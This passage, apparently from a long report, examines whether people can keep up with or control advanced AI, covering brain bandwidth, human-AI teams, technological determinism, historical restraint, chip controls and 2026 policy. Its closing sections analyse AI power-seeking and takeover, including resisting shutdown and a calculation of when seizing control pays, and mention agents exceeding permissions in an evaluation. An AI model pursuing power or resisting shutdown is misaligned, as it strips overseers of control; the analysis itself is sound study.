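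The brain is similarly limited in how fast it can take in information. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about seven hours to read a 100,000-word report that an AI can write in minutes. An implant that sent the same text to the visual part of the brain would hardly help, because the eyes already supply far more than the reader can absorb. A useful implant would have to deliver understanding, and nobody knows how to do that. Jiang doubts that an implant could deliver physical skills either. One pianist's brain activity would be of little use to another person, whose hands, muscles and habits are different.

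### Objections to the 10-bit estimate

The most important objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious activity. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that including activities such as walking could give much higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a longer version of this argument, by Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, which holds that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Paradromics offers a rough calculation. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and the body updates them ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes

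14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second.

The true figure would be lower, since joints do not move independently. But even if Sauerbrei is right, the extra capacity would be more useful for controlling a robot body than for keeping up with AI intellectually, because intellectual work such as designing an experiment or judging an argument is conscious.

Another estimate puts speech at 39 bits a second across 17 languages. It is higher largely because it takes less account of context, which lets a listener predict much of what comes next. Even if it were correct, people would be only about four times as fast as Zheng and Meister think, and a machine whose speed doubled every year would make up that difference in two years.

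The brain may also form plans faster than anyone has measured. Jiang points out that all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but added that nobody really knows the reason for it. Until someone does, it would be rash to rule out an implant that raises it.

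The number of bits in a choice does not show how much the choice matters. A manager who says yes or no to a proposal sends one bit, which may start a year's work for hundreds of people. Similarly, a person could direct very fast machines at 10 bits a second if the machines did as they were told. This is encouraging for human control but weakens the case for implants, because a keyboard would be enough.

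### Do people and AI work better together?

Nearly everyone who works with AI does so without an implant. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on human-AI teams. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

Whether working together helped depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong. Teams also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating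 things such as text.

A simple calculation shows how a useful partner can become a hindrance. Suppose an AI is right in a proportion *a* of cases. Its human partner corrects half of its mistakes but also wrongly overrules 3% of its right answers. The partner improves the results only if

0.5 × (1 − a) > 0.03 × a, which means a < 0.943.

If the AI is right 90 times in 100, the person corrects five mistakes and makes about three new ones. If the AI improves to 98 in 100, the same person corrects one mistake and still makes about three new ones.

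In 1998, a year after losing to a computer, Kasparov played a chess match in which both players could consult one. Teams of a person and a computer became known as "centaurs". In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers, largely because the amateurs were so good at managing their programs. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

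A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, is more encouraging. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI scored each image for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of the images while two read the riskiest. Earlier results showed that this cut the amount of reading by 44%. However, the trial did not test the AI alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own performance.

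People can also fail to benefit from the information an AI could give them. In a British experiment published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources such as search engines. Many had left out important symptoms, and a faster link to the model would not have told them which ones to mention.

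Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people bring to the team. In a 2025 Polish study, experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people will keep catching AI's mistakes.

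Even a good human partner slows the work, because the time a person needs to check it limits how much a faster AI can speed it up, as happens in AI research. The delay is worthwhile if mistakes would be serious and the person can find them. Human checking is a poor use of time when a computer can do it instead, as with mathematical proofs.

### Improving together

One response is to train AI to be a better partner. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should make collaboration an aim in itself. They would begin with AI that helps people do AI research, and later extend the approach to other subjects. The AI would improve through the research, and people would gain new knowledge and abilities. They call the result "co-superintelligence" and think it would be safer than AI that improves itself without people, because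 people would help develop the AI's values and limits as it improves.

Human-AI teams could probably improve, since developers usually test AI on its own. Suppose an AI explained its answers so well that the partner in the earlier calculation caught 80% of its mistakes and overruled only 1% of its right answers. The partner would then remain useful until the AI was right about 98.8% of the time, instead of 94.3%.

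Co-improvement would delay the point at which people become a hindrance, but not prevent it. It also depends on people learning fast enough to keep contributing, and they would be learning with the same slow brains. Companies in a race would still have a reason to leave people out. Researchers can try co-improvement now, without surgery, which is its great advantage over implants.

### Copying the brain

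Mind uploading, also called brain emulation, is the only form of merger that could get past the brain's speed limit. If a computer ran a copied brain a thousand times faster than the original, the copy could produce 10,000 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's measure. Building the copy would require a map of the brain's connections and an accurate model of how its cells behave.

Researchers have complete maps of brain wiring only for small animals. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with more than 500 million connections. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But the brain model supplied only general commands, such as "turn", and separate software produced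 the leg movements. The model also treated the neurons as far more alike than they are.

Mapping a brain's wiring is only the first step toward emulating it. Scientists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the whole animal.

The history of these maps gives a rough idea of how far off a human one might be. They grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024, which is nearly nine doublings, or one about every 4.3 years. Reaching the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take another 19 doublings. At the same pace, that would take a little over 80 years, until about 2107. This fits Hanson's guess of a century or so for emulation, though two maps are little evidence for a forecast.

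AI could speed this up greatly, since it already does much of the work of tracing cells through microscope images. But if uploading requires very capable AI, people will have to live with that AI before they can use uploading to catch up with it. Uploading would also not make the original person any faster. That person would not survive the methods used to make today's detailed maps, which cut the brain into thin slices.

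## Can the development be stopped or steered?

If people cannot keep up with machines by joining with them, they could still try to avoid building machines that surpass them, delay building them, or make them safer. Vinge and Sutton thought competition would defeat any such attempt. Some writers go further and argue that nobody can change the course of technology as a whole.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

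In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A basic capability is something like flight, which balloons, aeroplanes and helicopters all provide, so the conjecture does not imply that any particular machine is inevitable.

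Bostrom argues that today's priorities affect only how soon each capability arrives. If people neglect one line of research, progress elsewhere keeps making it easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. If a dangerous AI project cost $10 billion today and the cost halved every two years, after twenty years it would cost about $10 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to achieve, or people might be able to achieve it but never do so, even though research continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second way, so the conjecture cannot prove that such a ban would fail. Falling costs are a better argument against a ban, because they would make stricter enforcement necessary every year.

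The conjecture also gives no dates, and it does not apply if a catastrophe ends research. Bostrom adds that people can have a capability without using it. This is more reassuring about bombs than about superintelligence, because a superintelligence might act without anyone deciding to use it.

### Inventions with several inventors

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare this to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot stop it from reaching the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

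Their main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. There are now examples from AI too, such as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November 2026.

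These cases show that one inventor who holds back will rarely prevent an invention. Suppose ten groups could build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 90% chance of deciding not to. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But if a law or treaty covered all ten, their decisions would no longer be independent. Simultaneous invention is therefore a good argument against relying on individual conscience, but a weak one against collective rules.

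The examples also include only inventions that people made. Inventions that everyone decided against don't appear in a list of simultaneous inventions, so the list cannot show how often people make that decision.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, money, bureaucracies and standing armies. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago rejects this because people can push wheelbarrows. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical computer whose complexity nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century.

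Drago's examples are good evidence against a fixed order of invention, since the gaps lasted for centuries, but weaker evidence that a society can do without a useful technology forever. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, which has used wheels ever since. The Aztecs could go without carts partly because an ocean separated them from people who had carts, and no such barrier separates today's AI laboratories.

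### Competition and its exceptions

Military and economic competition better explains why societies might lose control of technology. In what the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls "military–economic adaptationism", states and companies that adopt a useful technology become richer or stronger, and their rivals have to copy them or lose ground. People still make every decision, but competition removes most of the alternatives. Dafoe thinks choice and determinism can both be real at different scales. A historian studying one workshop over ten years will mostly see people making choices, while one comparing continents over centuries will see how competition determined which choices lasted.

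Tudge and Schmitt write in *Acting Upon Us* (2026) that scholars of technology and society have "conclusively rejected" determinism, which they define as the idea that technology alone shapes society. Dafoe's account does not depend on that idea, because rivalry between people is a large part of the explanation.

If Dafoe is right, the pressure should weaken when competition weakens. Japanese armies used large numbers of guns in the civil wars of the sixteenth century. Japan then did little to develop them during more than two centuries of peace and near-isolation. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed within a few decades. This history supports determinism when rivals pose a threat, but it also suggests that an agreement between rivals could make restraint possible.

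Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained some technologies. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the test is whether people can restrain a technology with unique and immediate benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They expect AI to be such a technology, since a country that refused it would quickly fall far behind.

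Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, South Africa dismantled the ones it had built, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. This history suggests that countries can limit a very valuable technology even if they cannot eliminate it. Limiting superintelligence may not be enough, because a single uncontrollable one could be a disaster.

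Drago calls the Mechanize view unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up offered no decisive advantage. Testing the view requires estimating what a technology was worth separately from whether people resisted it, which some researchers have tried to do.

The essay by Barnett and colleagues ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this inconsistent, because someone who thought an outcome was inevitable would not need to do anything about it. But a person can consistently believe that something is bound to happen and that recruits will make it happen sooner. If a few engineers can change the timing, however, laws can presumably delay the outcome.

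Barnett and colleagues grant that delay is possible but do not want it, because they expect automation to bring medical cures and enormous wealth. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who also leans towards technological determinism, objects that they list possibilities without arguing for this hope. A determinist can therefore still want to slow AI down.

### At some time, soon, or in this form

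People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean that it will come eventually, soon, or in the form companies are now pursuing. Bostrom's conjecture supports only the claim that it will come eventually.

The difference between "at some time" and "soon" is easiest to see in numbers. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, the chance that it happens within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

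| Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If superintelligence has a fixed chance of arriving each year, however small, it will almost certainly arrive eventually. Yet a policy that cut the yearly chance from 2% to 0.1% would make its arrival this century unlikely instead of very likely. Even someone who could never rule out superintelligence would have good reason to support that policy, because the extra time could be used to make AI safe or to decide whether to build it at all.

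The event is not mathematically certain to happen eventually, because the yearly chance could fall. If that chance started at 2% and fell by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance that the event would ever happen would be only about one in three. But Bostrom's point about falling costs gives a reason to expect the yearly chance to rise unless governments keep tightening their rules.

Even if a technology is inevitable, its particular form may not be. Some kind of home refrigeration may have been inevitable, for example, but according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electricity industry influenced what consumers bought decades ago.

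The most important choice about AI's form may be whether to build tools that help people or agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues think this is a false choice and that agents will win, because tools need people to operate them, which limits how much work gets done. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present.

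Drago argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive by investing in the safer ones first, which is called differential technological development. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields", he writes, so developers could build defences against cyberattacks before better means of attack. Governments did something similar when they subsidised solar panels long before the panels could compete with coal. He also expects a large market for AI that helps workers keep their jobs.

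The comparison with solar power works well for defences, but less well for tools that keep people employed. A solar panel and a coal plant supply the same electricity, so a cheap enough panel can replace the plant. A tool for a human cleaner cannot fully replace a robot that needs no cleaner, and in many experiments on human-AI teams, the person became a hindrance when the AI was the better of the two. Drago himself thinks the opportunity could pass if too many people lose their jobs, because they could no longer afford such tools.

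*Human agency at stake*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but not that its benefits must go to a few owners. It argues that people still choose where and how fast to introduce a technology, and who gains from it. This could be right about ordinary automation, but with superintelligence it holds only if people still control the machines when the benefits are shared out.

### Five cases of restraint

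The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, collects historical cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. These cases are a useful test of determinism because they exclude technologies that people abandoned only because they did not work or were unprofitable.

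**Nuclear power** is the best measured of the five cases here. Some countries gave up a reliable source of electricity that causes little air pollution. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some of them lose billions or tens of billions of dollars a year as a result, as well as thousands or tens of thousands of lives. They therefore had a large incentive to use nuclear power, although other sources of electricity were available. Breaches were hardly an issue, because each country made its own decision and power stations are hard to hide. The restraint has held in Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, but not in Belgium, which repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power in 2025. Demand from data centres is now weakening the restraint. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart.

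**Human cloning** has been a plausible prospect since 1996, when Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep. As far as anyone knows, people have refrained from it for the thirty years since. A company called Clonaid said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided any proof. The incentive was weak, because few people wanted a child who was a genetic copy of someone else and the method was dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Barnett and colleagues are right that thirty years is only about one human generation, and that cloning would have given nobody a quick advantage.

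**Heritable gene editing** changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants would inherit. Under an informal ban, scientists gave up a possible way to prevent some genetic diseases. The medical incentive was moderate, since most couples at risk can have their embryos screened instead. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the ban by editing embryos that became twin girls, hoping to protect them from HIV. A journalist found evidence of the project in a public register of clinical trials. A third edited child was born, and a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. The restraint has mostly held, but commercial interest is growing. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

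**Biological weapons** offered a stronger incentive, because a country could use them to kill huge numbers of people cheaply. But they are hard to control and can infect the attacker's own side, and the most powerful countries already had nuclear weapons. A treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972, and most countries complied. The Soviet Union, one of the countries that mattered most, signed it but secretly violated it for about two decades, building the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

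Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and said nobody should create them. Some of the 38 had been working towards creating mirror bacteria, and gave up a possible way of producing mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly. The incentive to create the bacteria is still small, since chemists can make mirror-image molecules without a living cell and mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away. Nobody is known to have ignored the warning, but two years is too short to show much.

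These cases support part of the Mechanize argument, since restraint was easiest where the gain was small, slow or available in another way. But the value given up can still be enormous. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments it would need. The benefits would be spread across the world, though, and no company would collect most of them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) also draws on a study of trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, where the benefits again go mostly to the public.

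The Soviet and Chinese breaches came to light through an accident, a defector and a journalist. Similar sources could expose breaches of an AI ban, because large AI projects need many employees, any of whom might talk. But the Soviet programme lasted for years with tens of thousands of people involved, and an AI project that took only months could be finished before anyone spoke up.

### Chips, copies and money

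AI is easier to control than some of these technologies because training the most capable systems requires vast numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Governments could therefore restrict supply by regulating a few companies, and the United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

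Data centres are also hard to hide. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest one then operating, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, enough for several hundred thousand American homes. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so knowing where a data centre is does not reveal which they are doing. This may be why Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* treats the industry's dependence on massive computing infrastructure as a complication to enforcing a slowdown.

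Control through chips would also weaken over time. Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei's chips, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The gap is large, but China has a supply of chips that the United States does not control. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei chips already handled substantial traffic for one of its models.

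Better software also makes a fixed limit on computing power less effective. Forethought estimates that training becomes twice as efficient about every six months. At that rate, after five years, or ten doublings, training the same model would take only about a thousandth as much computing power, so a limit that stops it today would no longer do so. Progress in software would probably slow under a ban, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but governments would still have to keep lowering the limit.

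AI is harder to control than nuclear power because a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing. A company that breaks a ban on an AI model, or a thief who steals one, could run thousands of copies on ordinary rented computers, while a country that breaks a ban on nuclear power has to build each reactor separately. Rules about chips therefore work best before anyone has trained the model.

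The commercial incentive is also far stronger than for cloning. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that AI would be harder to restrain than nuclear power because its profits come faster. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, while a reactor takes many years to build. The faster return makes politicians less willing to pass strict rules.

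A ban on superintelligence alone would leave much of AI's commercial value intact, because companies could still sell less capable models. But those models would not satisfy a government that wanted a decisive military advantage, so nuclear weapons are probably a closer comparison than cloning. Governments limited nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, and they could limit AI in a similar way by controlling chips.

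### What governments and courts had done by December 2026

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | Outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits | 12 November | A halt to developing the most advanced models | Binding if it succeeds |
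| Appeal by the UN Secretary-General | 23 November | A global framework for AI risks within a year | None |

The White House accord is less ambitious than its name suggests, because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not specifically machines that far exceed human minds. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before the standards are settled. Audits could expose careless work, but the accord does not limit how capable a model can be.

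Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. They promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading AI powers does little to reduce the competition Dafoe describes, though shared alerts could help its members respond to accidents.

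António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants the framework to have independent oversight. He is also appealing to the countries missing from Paris, but he cannot compel them to act. His deadline could come too late, since Clark gave a 30% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2027.

Only the lawsuit seeks to stop development directly. The nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, which make it harder for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But laws about business practices are an unusual basis for ending a whole line of research, and a victory would not bind companies in China.

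### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a statement on slowing AI development as part of its report on self-improving AI. The company favoured having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier also did, in a way that everyone could verify. Fortune went further in its headline, reporting that Anthropic was urging a global pause.

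According to Anthropic, a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The company promised to research such a system and to bring policymakers and other AI companies together to discuss it. It did not promise to stop on its own, arguing that this would mainly change which company was in front.

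Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company had filed for a stock market listing the week before. In February it had also dropped its central pledge, which was to train no new AI system without first being sure that it had good enough safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said then that stopping while competitors went ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the warning was "a genuine call to slow down".

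The February decision and the June statement are consistent, because in both cases Anthropic would stop only if its rivals did. But this leaves it free to continue as long as a single serious competitor refuses. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) says that slowing AI down would probably be good if it were possible, but that commercial and geopolitical rivalries are "drowning out" the danger to the species. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, is helping to drive the AI race.

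A conditional promise could still be valuable. If every leading laboratory made the same promise and could check that the others were keeping it, they could all stop without losing their place. But checking would be difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic says that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead.

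Anthropic's example of successful verification is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of nuclear missiles. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and watched crews destroy the missiles. That treaty had only two parties, and the destroyed missiles could not be used again. A pause in AI would involve several countries and companies, and they would still have the chips they needed to resume training.

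## Who would be in charge if machines were more capable?

If nobody stopped the development of AI and machines became better than people at nearly all intellectual work, they would pass the test of performance. Whether they would also pass the tests of control and goals depends partly on how much power greater ability brings.

### The argument from other animals

Humans run the planet even though other animals are stronger and faster. The Edge essay *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* attributes this to thinking, because people can model a future and then act to bring it about. A machine that is much better at this might therefore displace humans as humans displaced other species.

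The comparison leaves out how long this took. Human brains reached roughly their present size some 300,000 years ago, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Besides individual intelligence, people needed tools, large groups that could work together and knowledge built up over many generations. AI could acquire these much faster, since it already learns from human writing and a computer can copy it in minutes.

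A bigger difference is that people design AI systems, own them and write the laws that govern them, while animals never had such control over people. An owner can cut off a system's electricity, and under present law the system cannot own property. Human rule over animals is therefore weak evidence that machines will rule people, and the difference also weakens Sutton's case for succession. But these advantages help people only while they can spot a system's faults and manage without it.

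A machine can also be powerful without being very capable. In IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey, Gary Marcus said he worried more about machines having too much power than about their being too smart. He pointed out that a president can do a lot of damage whatever their IQ. Similarly, a simple program with authority to launch missiles would have enormous power but almost no intelligence. People can decide separately how smart to make a machine and how much authority to give it, though the better it does the work, the more reason they have to give it authority.

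### Could people stay in charge as owners?

Robin Hanson, who expected computers to take over almost all jobs, said in the same survey that retired humans would still own most of the capital, such as factories, computers and companies. Their wealth would double as fast as the economy, so collectively they would get rich very quickly.

A very small number of them might own most of that wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell notes that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell suggests that the figure for incomes might settle at around 0.95 if wages disappeared. The highest on record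 for any country is 0.63. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people with little savings might be unable to support themselves, so they examine ways to redistribute the gains.

Owners can also lose their lead. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people with the landed aristocracy, who held most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began and controlled politics too. Within a century or two they had lost their dominance, often peacefully, because the new fortunes came from factories and railways instead of land. Beren argues that even a small leak would eventually do the same to people. If 1% of the human share passes to AI systems in each round of investment, then after n rounds people own

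0.99ⁿ of the economy,

which is about half after 69 rounds. But a shrinking share can still be a growing fortune. If the economy doubles in each round, people own 90% of it after ten rounds, and that 90% is worth 926 times what they started with. Beren accepts that people might live better than ever while they lose power.

For wealth to pass from people to AI systems, the systems would have to own property, and it is not obvious why they would. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which criticizes arguments that this will happen, points out that a person can let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the profits.

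### What would protect human property?

Retired owners would depend on machines that no longer needed them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares their position to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need neighbours who will respect their property, whether or not those neighbours share their values. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson gives three reasons why working people don't rob today's retirees, who could hardly stop them: a mass robbery would be hard to organise, everyone who took part would fear being next, and retirees have friends and relatives among the people who would have to do the robbing. Robots that relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves would have similar reasons to leave people alone.

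In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive gives the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take everything and easily win the war that followed. Guive thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would then feel their property was safe, and the economy would collapse.

This protection depends on how much of the property AI systems already own. Suppose seizing human property would make the AI systems' own property 10% less valuable, because its owners would fear being next. If AI systems own 95% of everything, they would lose 9.5% of the total to gain 5%. If they own only 10%, they would lose 1% to gain 90%. The protection is therefore weakest in Hanson's scenario, where people own most of the capital.

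The comparison with retirees is also weak because workers expect to grow old, and so have a reason to protect pensions, whereas no AI expects to become human. A comparison with animals suggests even less protection for people, since humans do not give chimpanzees property rights. But people are in a better position than chimpanzees, because they can negotiate with machines and already have a legal system that machines could join.

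Guive accepts that the argument fails if a single AI becomes far more powerful than everyone else, since it would have nobody to fear. It also fails if AI systems can cooperate so well that they rob people and still trust one another. The historical evidence is mixed. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, but in Tasmania, where colonists and inhabitants had no shared law, the colonists took everything.

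Some writers therefore want AI systems to have something to lose. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, argues that humanity's shares and welfare payments will have value only if the present legal system survives, so AI systems should benefit from it too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) compare the position of people and AI systems under present law to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. They propose contract and property rights for AI so that both sides gain more from peace. But if AI systems could own property, the leak that Beren describes could begin.

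### AI that seizes power

An AI might try to take control because control would help it achieve its other goals. A machine with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of counting grains of sand can both do more if they have more computers and nobody switches them off. Bostrom and others use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some means are useful for almost any end.

In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about one part of this idea. In a simplified version, an agent can reach any of 99 outcomes if it stays on, and being switched off is one more outcome. If the agent values all 100 at random, being off ranks highest only 1% of the time, so 99% of random goals give it a reason to resist being switched off.

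In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorem falls well short of what the argument needs. He separates three claims:

- Power would help an agent achieve most goals.
- Most intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI could likewise find power useful and still not be willing to cause a catastrophe to get it.

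He also shows that counting outcomes can lead to implausible conclusions. In his example, the off state is replaced with a "Dreamland" of 900 harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, which the agent can never leave once it enters. Dreamland then contains 900 of the 999 possible outcomes, so by the same reasoning about 90% of random goals would lead the agent to go there. If developers could control AI just by adding harmless states, there would be little to worry about. But if a clever AI would see that all the sheep-counting amounts to the same thing, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do.

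Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random either. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused on moral grounds. That shows the model recognised the problem, but a chatbot's answers are weak evidence of how an agent will act when it has a task to finish. In July 2026, AI agents exceeded their permissions during an evaluation, and people shut them down.

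Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument. He agrees that power is useful for most goals, but notes that this fact is often a poor guide to what an agent will choose. Depending on their goals, one agent may gain more power from a million dollars and another from a laboratory. The fact is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

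Such an agent could be restrained by what it can gain lawfully. Suppose an AI could get a fraction c of what it wants by obeying the law, all of it by seizing control, and nothing if the attempt failed. On average, it gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is greater than c. If lawful work would get it 60% of what it wants, it needs a chance above 60%, but if lawful work would get it only 5%, a 6% chance is enough. This supports the case for AI rights, since, as Guive points out, even a machine that wanted nothing but paperclips could earn money and buy them. But as AI becomes more capable, its chance of success rises, and near certainty of winning would tempt any agent that does not care what happens to people. Greater ability makes a mistake in an AI's goals more dangerous, even though it does not give the AI a desire for power.

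### Giving up control bit by bit

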